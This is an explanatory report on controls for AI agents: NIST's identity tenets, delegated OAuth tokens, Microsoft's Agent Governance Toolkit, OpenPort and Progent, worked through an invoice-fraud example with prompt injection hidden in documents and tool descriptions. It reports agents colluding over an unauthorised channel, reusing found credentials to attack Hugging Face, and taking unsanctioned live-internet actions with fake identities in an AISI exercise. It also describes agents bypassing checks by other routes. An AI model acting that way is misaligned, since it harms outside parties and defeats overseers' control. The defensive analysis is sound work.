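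Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed WebMCP as a way for a web page to offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. The page describes its tools much as an MCP server does, and the browser passes the list to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the page's own code runs in the user's signed-in session. The site does not need to run an MCP server. The tools are available only while the page is open.

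The printing supplier could use it to offer one tool that explains a price and another that disputes an invoice. The assistant would no longer have to guess which button to press, and the supplier could record that each call came from an agent and ask the manager to confirm the serious ones. The proposal, which is at an earlier stage than Web Bot Auth, comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, outside the consortium's formal standards process. Google opened an early preview of it to developers using Chrome in February 2026.

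WebMCP adds tools to a page but removes nothing, so an agent that finds no suitable tool, or ignores those available, can still click every button the manager could. A malicious page could also hide instructions in its tool descriptions, as a dishonest MCP server can. The supplier would be safest enforcing its limits on its own servers. For instance, it could refuse to change an account's bank details until a person has confirmed the change by another route, whether the request came from a WebMCP tool, an agent's click or the manager herself.

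## NIST's ten tenets: identity and delegated permission across vendors

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which company operates an agent, but not whom the agent is acting for or what that person allowed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem. NIST can't punish companies that ignore its technical guidance, but the guidance influences federal agencies and the companies that sell to them. On 27 October 2026, it published ten design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities and permissions. Booth (2026) set them out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with two colleagues from NIST and one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

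### A concept paper and more than 600 replies

The tenets come from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations with commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. It started with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), which was open for comment until 2 April. The paper asked how agents differ from other software, how an organisation might identify them, and how much support people were seeing for protocols such as MCP. It also asked about prompt injection, auditing and non-repudiation (ensuring that whoever authorised an action can't plausibly deny it later).

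NIST kept the scope fairly narrow. It left out language models that work alone and systems that only look up documents to help a model answer, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST also chose to adapt existing identity standards instead of developing a new framework.

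The paper drew around 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, gave that figure at an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said respondents disagreed about whether agents need radically new standards or updates to the old ones, and that more of them preferred updates. Many respondents presumably sell products built on the old standards, so their preference is weak evidence that updates will be enough.

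NIST had separately asked about the security of agents in general, and the answers help explain why it wants controls outside the model. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that Perplexity, Elastic and the security company CrowdStrike, among others, wanted at least one "deterministic" layer of enforcement outside the model. Such a layer is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the request is. Another filing cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

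### Five old habits

NIST's 27 August post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the replies to the concept paper, describes five bad habits that agents have revived.

The first is sharing passwords. If the office manager gives the assistant her password, the accounting service records both users' actions under her account, so no one can tell from its log whether she or the assistant changed a supplier's bank details. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

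Developers also give agents API keys and tokens that last for months, because this is often the fastest way to get something working. Such credentials generally work for anyone who holds them, as the Drift thieves showed, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the guidelines emphasise verifying tokens, managing them throughout their life and monitoring their use.

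Broad access is a problem with human employees too, but an agent may try many ways to finish a task within minutes, while an employee rarely tries every possible one. NIST warns that agents with broad access could delete entire datasets, and that even a tightly restricted agent might find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The fourth habit, running agents on people's own computers under their own user accounts, makes this worse because the agent starts with all of that person's permissions. NIST suggests confining these agents to a sandbox.

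The fifth habit is asking a person to approve too many things, which NIST thinks leads people to approve without reading.

NIST calls these decades-old problems with known remedies. That is convincing for shared passwords and long-lived tokens, which persist mainly because they are convenient, but less so for broad access. OAuth has let services offer narrow permissions for more than a decade, yet customers still gave Drift access to their support cases. NIST also concedes that moving to modern systems doesn't automatically solve the problem.

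### What the tenets require

The tenets apply to both businesses and consumers. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their main requirements. The table lists these requirements alongside the failures they would prevent.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | A shared login hides whether a person or an agent acted |
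| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | An agent keeps running and nobody answers for it |
| The agent has minimal access | A misled agent does more damage than its task required |
| Access is temporary, and someone can revoke it | A stolen or forgotten credential keeps working |
| A person gets involved when the stakes rise | An agent takes a costly step on its own judgement |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Hidden text tricks an agent into expanding its own access |
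| Access decisions are deterministic | An attacker talks the system into an exception |
| The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter | An agent, or someone controlling it, erases the evidence |

NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are safeguards meant to make the model itself refuse. The requirements also depend on one another. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and deterministic decisions. A firm that adopted only delegation would have a precise record of which agent paid a fraudster, but would not have prevented the payment.

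Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, where it runs, and which data, tools and skills it can use. This is sensible, since few firms would want to treat a restaurant booking like a bank transfer, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the deployer. NIST also acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with example systems and build details. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since September.

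### Standards for passing on permission

The easiest way to give an agent access is to hand it the user's token. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls this impersonation, because the agent is indistinguishable from the user and inherits all the user's rights. If it then calls other agents, they all appear in the logs as the same person. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives explicit, limited permissions. Red Hat sells software for running agents, but the distinction between impersonation and delegation is standard in computer security.

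Delegation between companies needs several mechanisms. NIST's August post names most of those below, and some are further along than others.

| Mechanism | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) | Gives each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity | Finished specification from an open-source project |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Helps programs on different systems prove their identity to one another | In development at the IETF |
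| OAuth token exchange | Swaps one token for another with a different recipient or permissions | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Identity Assertion grant | Lets one company's login system vouch for a user to another company's service | In development at the IETF |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) | Expresses detailed permissions, such as a payee and an amount | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | Binds a token to a secret key | IETF standard since 2023 |
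| Transaction Tokens | Carry the user's identity and the original request through a chain of programs | In development at the IETF |
| AuthZEN | Gives services a common way to ask a separate policy engine for a decision | Finished OpenID Foundation specification |

SPIFFE lets a program prove what it is without storing a password that somebody could steal. The infrastructure that starts the program can already identify it, so it issues a certificate that names the program and expires soon afterwards, often within hours. It keeps renewing the certificate while the program runs. Ten copies of the assistant working for ten employees may all have the same name, so something else has to show whom each copy is working for.

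OAuth's traditional permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "payments.write". They usually can't specify limits such as "up to $480, to this supplier", so a service must allow or refuse the whole category. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) replace the label with a structured description of the action, which the user's approval page can also show.

DPoP is one way to bind a token to its holder's key. Its signature covers the address and time of each request but not the contents, so it doesn't stop a misled agent from signing a bad payment with its own key.

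Transaction Tokens would give related requests a shared reference number, which the scattered logs in the invoice example lacked. But the draft standard is meant for programs within one organisation's systems, so the reference wouldn't automatically reach the supplier. The Identity Assertion grant does work across organisations. An employee's login system issues a signed statement about the employee to another company's service, which exchanges it for a token of its own. This spares the employee another approval screen and lets the employer refuse the connection centrally, but it works only if the other company already trusts the employer's login system.

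Nobody has yet turned all this into a standard for agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* lists one attempt, by Kasselman and colleagues, as an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard.

### One payment through two agents and three companies

A simplified version of the invoice task, with invented amounts, shows how the mechanisms could work together. The firm has a $480 purchase order for printing. The assistant delegates checking the order and paying to a payments agent that the firm rents from another vendor. The payments agent then calls the accounting service, which belongs to a third company.

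Each party in the chain has limits. The manager may read purchase orders and invoices, pay any approved supplier up to $10,000, and change suppliers' bank details. The firm lets the assistant read the same documents and pay approved suppliers up to $2,000, whoever is using it. The payments agent may read purchase orders and pay up to $1,000. The accounting service lets agents pay only into bank accounts that the finance department has approved. The task concerns one supplier and $480.

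The rule is that an action is allowed only if every one of these limits allows it. Call the manager's permissions M, the assistant's A, the payments agent's P, the accounting service's rules S and the needs of the task T. The authority at each step is then an intersection, the set of actions that all the sets have in common:

- the assistant gets M ∩ A ∩ T
- the payments agent gets M ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P
- the accounting service accepts M ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P ∩ S

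Each additional set can remove permissions but never add any. For a spending limit, the intersection is simply the lowest figure, here $480.

Three signed tokens carry this authority between the companies. The names in code style are those used in the OAuth standards.

| Field | Token 1: assistant to payments agent | Token 2: firm to accounting company | Token 3: payments agent to accounting service |
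|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The firm | The firm | The accounting company |
| Subject (`sub`) | The manager | The manager | The manager |
| Actor (`act`) | The assistant | The payments agent, after the assistant | The payments agent, after the assistant |
| Audience (`aud`) | The payments agent | The accounting company's token server | The accounting service |
| Permissions (`authorization_details`) | Read the printing supplier's orders and invoices; pay it up to $480 | Read its orders; pay it up to $480 | Read its orders; make one payment of up to $480 to its approved account |
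| Expiry (`exp`) | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bound key (`cnf`) | None | None | The payments agent's key |

The manager approves the task on a page that shows the supplier and the amount, and the firm's token server issues token 1. The assistant passes it to the payments agent, which can't use it at the accounting service because it was issued for a different audience. The payments agent uses SPIFFE to prove its identity to the firm's server and exchanges token 1 for token 2. In the exchange, the server drops the permission to read invoices, which the payments agent isn't allowed to have. The accounting company checks the firm's signature on token 2, applies its own rules and issues token 3. From then on, the accounting service checks every request against token 3 and verifies the DPoP signature.

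Suppose the fraudster's hidden text in the invoice misleads both agents. The payments agent tries to pay the fraudster's account, and the accounting service refuses because that account isn't in token 3. The agent might then ask the firm's server for permission to change the supplier's bank details. The manager has that permission, but it was never in token 1, so the server can't pass it on. If the assistant had been impersonating the manager, both requests would have looked like hers and could have succeeded.

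The intersection rule also prevents the confused deputy problem when an agent works for several people. An intern who may only read purchase orders could ask the payments agent to pay somebody. The agent is allowed to make payments, so a service that checked only the agent's rights would accept the request. Under the intersection rule, the service also checks the intern's rights and rejects the payment.

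The token exchange standard doesn't guarantee that a new token is narrower than the old one, so the firm has to configure its server to enforce that. The standard also requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and to treat earlier actors as information only. The assistant's name in token 3 is therefore useful to an investigator, but the accounting service can't use it to block a payment. If the firm distrusts the assistant, its own server has to act on that before issuing token 2.

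Current practice is also messier than the example. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* notes that existing tools handle one step of delegation better than many steps or several people. The Identity Assertion grant is unfinished. Vendors would also have to agree on how a token expresses "pay up to $480", because RAR standardises the overall structure and leaves most of the contents to each industry or service.

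### What two industry papers add

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry alliance, have both published papers on agent identity, and the two organizations' papers are useful for different things.

The foundation's paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), appeared four months before NIST's concept paper. Its use cases include several that are absent from the invoice chain: agents that recruit further agents, which recruit others in turn; tasks that continue long after the user has gone; and one agent that works for several people at once. The last is difficult for the intersection rule. If an assistant serves a whole department, limiting it to what every member is allowed to do could leave it almost useless, while letting it combine their permissions could reveal one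 person's files to another.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is closer to a manual. It directs security managers, system architects and engineers to different sections, and puts protocol and product details in appendices. It deliberately leaves out model training, content safety and wider governance. A deployer building something this year would probably find it more useful than the foundation's paper, which is better on unsolved problems.

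In a separate reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said people and agents expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing. A firm following the tenets can demand a token limited to one supplier and $480, but it can get one only if the tool provider offers it.

### Permissions limit an agent's reach, not its purpose

A reader who commented on NIST's August post objected that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The invoice chain has this weakness. If the printing supplier billed for paper it never delivered and the assistant believed the bill, every token would be valid and the payment would go through. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometrics company, made a similar complaint at the conference where Galluzzo spoke. He said an agent may show it was properly authenticated even though nobody has verified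 the specific intent.

The tenets can limit the damage from such a mistake, but they can't ensure that the assistant judges correctly. Cloudflare proposes going further by checking each action against the agent's identity, its task and what it has already accessed. Permissions could only shrink as the task went on. An agent that had read a confidential file might lose the ability to send email, which would block a common way of stealing data. But a rule that an agent can't pay anyone after reading an outside web page would also stop the assistant from paying the printing supplier, since it has to consult the portal first. Somebody has to write rules that separate dangerous sequences of actions from necessary ones, and Cloudflare, which sells security services, has an interest in making that sound manageable.

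The payment cap can also block legitimate payments. If higher paper prices bring the bill to $520, the accounting service refuses the legitimate payment just as it refuses the fraudulent one. NIST asked in its concept paper how to apply least privilege when an agent's needs change as it works, and no token format solves this problem. The firm can set a looser cap, which could also let a larger fraudulent payment through, or ask the manager about the extra $40.

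Approval can also become outdated as an agent gains new abilities. The Kantara Initiative, which assesses identity services, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Permission to read a customer database is riskier once the agent can also publish web pages. Kantara also warns that somebody else could use an agent's identity if it remains after a firm has retired the agent.

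The same article describes a more serious failure, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, set up an unauthorised communication channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with one another. If those credentials worked for anyone who held them, a chain of delegation would not have stopped the agents from using them. Binding the credentials to keys would have made copies less useful, but the agents also exploited other vulnerabilities.

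### Where trust between companies comes from

The accounting company accepts token 2 because it can verify the firm's signature. It must already have the firm's public key and some reason to believe the firm checks its agents properly. A large customer might arrange this when it sets up its employees' logins. The printing supplier has no such arrangement with the office manager's firm, and probably doesn't want to negotiate one with every customer whose agent asks about an invoice.

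Several companies have proposed ways to provide this trust. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, suggested to NIST that agents' names be based on domains, according to the Technology Policy Institute. A supplier could then confirm that an agent belongs to the firm's website. This would be cheap and familiar, but anyone can register a domain, including a fraudster who picks a name close to the firm's. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, wants NIST to test OAuth against signed credentials that an agent carries, based on technology that some US states already use for mobile driving licences. With signed credentials, the supplier wouldn't need a live connection to the firm's token server, but it would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

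NIST expects consumer services to have a harder time than businesses. An employer can require its agents to register, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers choose. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is considering credentials that tie agents to their users. This work is at an early stage and needs vendors to cooperate, and a better credential wouldn't change Perplexity's reasons for not identifying Comet. NIST concludes that the secure method must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

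### When people approve everything

When an agent needs something unexpected, it can ask the manager. NIST's August post says a person may need to approve some actions, but warns about consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. The post compares this to a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can have the same effect on its user without any attacker.

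The invoice task could easily produce six approval requests, for the mailbox, the skill, the purchase order, the portal, the supplier's agent and the payment. A manager with ten invoices would see sixty, nearly all of them harmless. If the one about the fraudster's account looks much like the others, she may well approve it. The firm's log would then contain her valid approval, which the assistant's vendor could use to argue that the loss was her fault. NIST makes the related point that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide.

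A malicious MCP server could also pause a call to ask the user for a password, which would let the agent or server impersonate the user. MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way, but a user who is used to answering an agent's questions may still provide the password.

NIST's answer is partly to reduce the number of approvals. If the tokens are narrow and short-lived, the manager doesn't have to confirm harmless steps, and requests become rare enough for her to notice. NIST also points to "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of intended actions in advance. The manager might approve one plan to check the purchase order, ask the supplier about any difference, and pay up to $480. The assistant would then need her approval only to depart from the plan, for instance to pay the extra $40.

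This should help with routine work, provided that software outside the model enforces the plan. If the plan is only an instruction to the assistant, hidden text in an invoice can make it do something else. A plan can also be too vague, since "resolve any discrepancy with the supplier" would cover almost anything. A manager who approves sixty requests without reading them might do the same with ten plans, especially if each is a page long.

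NIST gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests, or for how much flight plans improve their decisions. A high approval rate wouldn't by itself show that people were careless, because a careful manager would also approve nearly everything if most requests were legitimate. A better measure would come from mixing fraudulent requests with legitimate ones and counting how many of each people approve, once with separate prompts and once with a flight plan.

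## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: checking each tool call

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, found that agents had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise when nothing enforced those limits. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise, in which models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

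The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, since AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the incident an authority failure because the agents could do more than anyone meant to authorize. He contrasts it with the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents defeated the controls around them.

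Models with alignment training had not seemed to need an instruction to leave real people alone, so AISI hadn't given the agents one, and the incident doesn't test whether it would have worked. The incident still shows the risk of opening a channel for one purpose and relying on the model to use it for nothing else. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

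Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, argue against relying on instructions to control an agent, because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore its prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes them as saying that "the model is never the control". They consider it most critical to refuse tool calls by default, so that an agent can make only the calls a rule explicitly allows.

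### How the toolkit handles a call

In April, Microsoft (2026) launched the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for applying such rules. Developers build it into an agent's application, between the model's request for a tool and the tool itself. It works with MCP servers, direct interfaces, and messages between agents, as long as the developer sends those calls through it.

The toolkit scans each tool's description before the model reads it. In Microsoft's example, a tool has the misspelt name "read_flie" and a description containing an instruction to send every file to an outside address. The scanner gives it a risk score of 85 out of 100. Microsoft suggests rejecting any tool that scores above 30, but tells firms to adjust the threshold to the number of false alarms they can accept.

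Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000. The score falls when the agent breaks a rule and can recover if the agent follows the rules again.

When the model requests a tool, a deterministic policy engine checks the agent, the tool and the inputs against written rules before the call goes out. The engine can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. The rules are in a separate file, so a security team can review them without reading the agent's code. If two rules conflict, the firm's settings determine which one applies. Under the most cautious setting, any rule that refuses the call overrides those that would allow it.

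After the tool has run, the toolkit checks the result for planted instructions and exposed credentials before passing it to the model. It also logs the request and the decision. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This gives good evidence of tampering if someone keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the tamperer can't change it. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* cautions that the log records attempts, not outcomes. If the accounting service accepted a payment request and the bank later rejected the transfer, the log would still show an allowed payment.

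The toolkit's checks add little delay. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) found that the checks and the log entry typically added 0.07 milliseconds to an action, while a model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds to reply. The test ran inside a single program with no network. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each exchange between agents on different machines, which is still short compared with the model's reply time.

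### A rule for the printing invoice

For the $480 printing order, the firm's rule might look like this in simplified notation:

```
default: refuse
rule: pay-printing-invoice
  tool: pay_supplier
  payee: the printing supplier's approved account
  allow if: amount <= 480
  ask the manager if: 480 < amount <= 600
```

| Call the assistant requests | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $480 to the approved account | Allowed | The payee and amount both fit the rule |
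| Pay $480 to the fraudster's account | Refused | No rule covers this payee, so the default applies |
| Pay $520 to the approved account | Escalated to the manager | The amount is above the order but within the range she can approve |

The default stops the fraud even if nobody foresaw it. The firm's own software refuses the call before it leaves, so the firm doesn't need the accounting service to offer a token limited to one supplier and $480.

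But the default depends on how the developer sets up the toolkit. Microsoft's sample policy refuses calls by default. If the developer forgets to load any policy, however, every call goes through, and Microsoft acknowledges that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode prevents this, but the developer has to turn it on.

Somebody also has to write the rule. The $480 figure is right for only one order, so the application would have to look up each purchase order and pass the amount to the policy engine. A firm as small as the office manager's would probably use rules written by its assistant's vendor, and would lose the money if those rules were wrong. Microsoft tells users that they are responsible for validating their own implementation.

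### What the 26.67% figure measures

Microsoft supports its case against relying on prompts with an internal test of a model that had safety instructions in its prompt and no other protection. The test used 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts, matched to a list of the ten main risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Microsoft reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% and says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 of the 45.

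The 45 prompts are a small sample, and Microsoft chose them for their fit with OWASP's list. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 16% and 41%. Microsoft's post also doesn't name the model, and the choice of model can make a large difference. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard set of attacks on agents with no added defence succeeded 39.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models may do better still, but a firm would not want its payments to depend on a defence that fails even one time in fifteen.

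The post doesn't report a violation rate for the same prompts with the toolkit running. The test therefore supports having some check outside the model, but doesn't show how well the toolkit works.

### OpenPort's drafts and refusal codes

A deployer uses Microsoft's toolkit to check its own agent. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tool provider does the checking instead, using a gateway that it runs in front of its application. The specification, published in February, works with any model or agent software. Accentrust, a company where Zhu and Wang work, maintains it.

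An OpenPort gateway refuses whatever the provider hasn't explicitly allowed and shows an agent only the tools its credential permits. For each request, it checks the credential, the network address, the request rate, the agent's permissions and the customer's boundaries, in the same order. If a check fails, the gateway returns a standard code for that failure.

Calls that change something are "draft-first". When the assistant asks to pay the printing supplier, the accounting service creates a draft payment, which someone at the firm approves or rejects. The assistant can pay directly only if the firm has enabled this, and the specification recommends a time limit.

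The firm can require a preview for high-risk actions. The agent submits the payment, and the gateway returns a summary of its effects with a fingerprint of the whole request. If the payee or the amount changes before the payment goes out, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway refuses the payment. An optional feature fingerprints the state of the underlying record, so if somebody changes the supplier's bank details after the manager approves the payment, the gateway refuses it and requires a new approval.

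| Refusal or status code | Meaning in the invoice task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| `agent.scope_denied` | The credential doesn't include payments | Request more access only if someone has explicitly approved it |
| `agent.policy_denied` | The firm's policy forbids this request | Tell a person, and don't retry blindly |
| `agent.auto_execute_disabled` | The payment is waiting as a draft | Wait for approval |
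| `agent.precondition_failed` | The supplier's record has changed since the preview | Get a new preview and a new approval |
| `agent.idempotency_replay` | This payment has already gone through | Treat it as done |

With common codes, an agent could respond sensibly to a refusal from a provider it had never used. Each service now words its errors differently, so a model has to guess whether "request failed" means that it should wait, ask or try again. An agent can ignore the codes, so the gateway still has to refuse when it does.

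Drafts are a strong defence against prompt injection, since hidden text in an invoice can produce only a draft. But they also give people more requests to approve, which risks the consent fatigue that NIST describes. Zhu and colleagues evaluate OpenPort mainly by testing whether a reference version follows the specification, and these tests don't show how carefully people review the drafts.

### Progent's changing rules

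Writing a separate policy by hand for every task would take too long. Progent, from Shi and colleagues at the University of California and the National University of Singapore, has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows.

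An agent's needs often change during a task, so the model can propose changes to the policy. If the proposed policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares the two policies.

In the invoice task, the policy might at first allow payments to any approved supplier. Once the assistant has found the invoice, the model could restrict payments to the printing supplier without approval. If hidden text then caused the model to try to add the fraudster's account, the solver would detect that this expands the agent's permissions, and the change would not take effect without approval.

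Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with instructions planted in the tools' results, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten scenarios. GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. Except where the table gives another setting, the simulated user approved every expansion, to represent a careless user.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without defence | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
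|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, with the initial policy left unchanged | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with a security-conscious person approving policies | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues chart task completion and describe it as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable to the undefended agent's on ASB. With other models, completion held steady or fell marginally when there was no attack, and rose under attack. Completion was also higher when the policy could change during a task than when the initial policy stayed in place. If these results carry over to real work, a firm could gain a lot of security with little loss of usefulness.

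Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would seldom have to approve one. The figure is low partly because the setup allowed harmless read-only tools from the start. The person in the strictest test also reviewed the initial policy for every task and knew enough to reject suspicious payees, and a manager in a hurry would probably do worse.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because the user had asked it to book a hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead the update process to loosen them. Requiring approval for policy changes is a reasonable safeguard against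 such loosening if the person approving can recognise a bad change. When Shi and colleagues attacked the update process itself, with every change approved, the attack success rate rose only marginally.

### Calls that take another route

Geordie's objection to gateways also applies to these checks, which don't cover calls that bypass them. Microsoft's toolkit runs inside the agent's application and doesn't isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. If the assistant can also run commands, it could contact the accounting service directly, and the printing rule would have no effect.

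Progent has a similar gap. When it runs as a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's traffic, it misses tools built into the agent. A developer can cover those tools by adding a few lines to the agent's code, but a customer who buys a finished product usually can't. Progent also doesn't yet handle clicks on a screen, so it doesn't cover the browser. OpenPort assumes its gateway is the only way into the application, but most accounting services also have a website where the manager can sign in.

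A refusal may lead an agent to try an unguarded route. AISI found that its agents kept looking for a way through when the task was hard. When Progent blocks a call, it suggests by default that the agent try other tools or inputs. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but OpenPort's advice to involve a person seems safer when the agent has other channels open.

One good remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. Bhushan recommends that a gateway hold them and attach a short-lived one to a call only after the policy check succeeds. An agent that went around the gateway would then reach the accounting service without a credential. This doesn't help when the agent controls a browser where the manager is already signed in.

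Controls on the agent's own machine can cover more routes. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security products can now find 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Microsoft can give these agents their own identities and apply policies to them, even if their makers never integrated them with its products. A feature called Dynamic Permissions limits an agent to what its approved task needs and never gives it more authority than its user has. AISI's planned network controls would also apply whichever tool an agent used, since the command line and the browser both need the network to reach outside systems.

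This suits a large company that already manages its employees' computers. It is less practical for the office manager's firm, and it can't cover the supplier's agent, which runs on somebody else's machine. A check before the call would also have missed the Postmark package's hidden recipient, although Microsoft counts supply-chain attacks among the MCP risks its toolkit fully covers.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

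A call that passes every check can still be part of a harmful sequence. In Microsoft's example, a policy lets an agent read a database and send Slack messages, so the agent could post the customer list to a public channel using only permitted calls. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a policy that caps payments at $1,000. An agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. Another agent, which has permission to open individual customer records, opens 200 of them and compiles a database that no employee has permission to export.

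Human approval doesn't always close this gap. In another example from Forrester, an agent must ask a manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the low price and fast delivery but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed audit. The manager approves, which is reasonable given what she has seen.

Forrester made up these examples and doesn't estimate how common such failures are. But the printing rule has the same weakness, since it allows any number of payments of up to $480. If the assistant paid, received no confirmation and paid again, the rule would allow both payments. OpenPort's protection against duplicates might not help, because the assistant supplies the key that identifies each payment, and a retry with a new key would count as a new payment.

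Forrester describes a better solution from companies that make business process software. They tie each payment to its invoice number and allow only one payment per invoice, however many transfers the agent attempts. The accounting service is the best place for this rule because every payment passes through it, whichever agent or channel the request comes from. Leaks of customer data are harder to prevent because the agent may read the data through one company's tool and send it through another's.

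Microsoft has since extended its toolkit with the Agent Control Specification, which allows rules about sequences of actions. It defines eight points at which software can check an agent, including before and after each model reply and each tool call. At each point, the application gives the policy engine a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier calls and the sensitivity of what the agent has read. A rule could therefore block the Slack message because the agent had opened the customer database. The application still has to keep that history, and, as with Cloudflare's shrinking permissions, someone has to anticipate dangerous combinations.

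Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving any single agent the especially dangerous combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The invoice assistant has all three. The firm could split the work so that one agent reads the supplier's documents and passes only an invoice number and an amount to a second agent, which makes the payment. This would keep instructions hidden in the documents from reaching the second agent, though a false amount could still get through.

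Other vendors check an agent's whole plan before it starts, or stop a run that departs from the agent's usual behaviour. Forrester thinks no vendor has yet solved all the examples Forrester gives. A model can carry out the same task in different ways, so it is hard to specify an approved plan or define normal behaviour.

### Two standards with the same initials

A firm with agents from several vendors may have to write the same rule in several formats and combine several kinds of log. In spring 2026, Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) found no standard for passing a policy change between products. The main shared format for recording what agents do, from the open-source OpenTelemetry project, was still experimental. Even so, 40% of the 47 technology vendors that Forrester polled said buyers were explicitly asking for a product to control agents.

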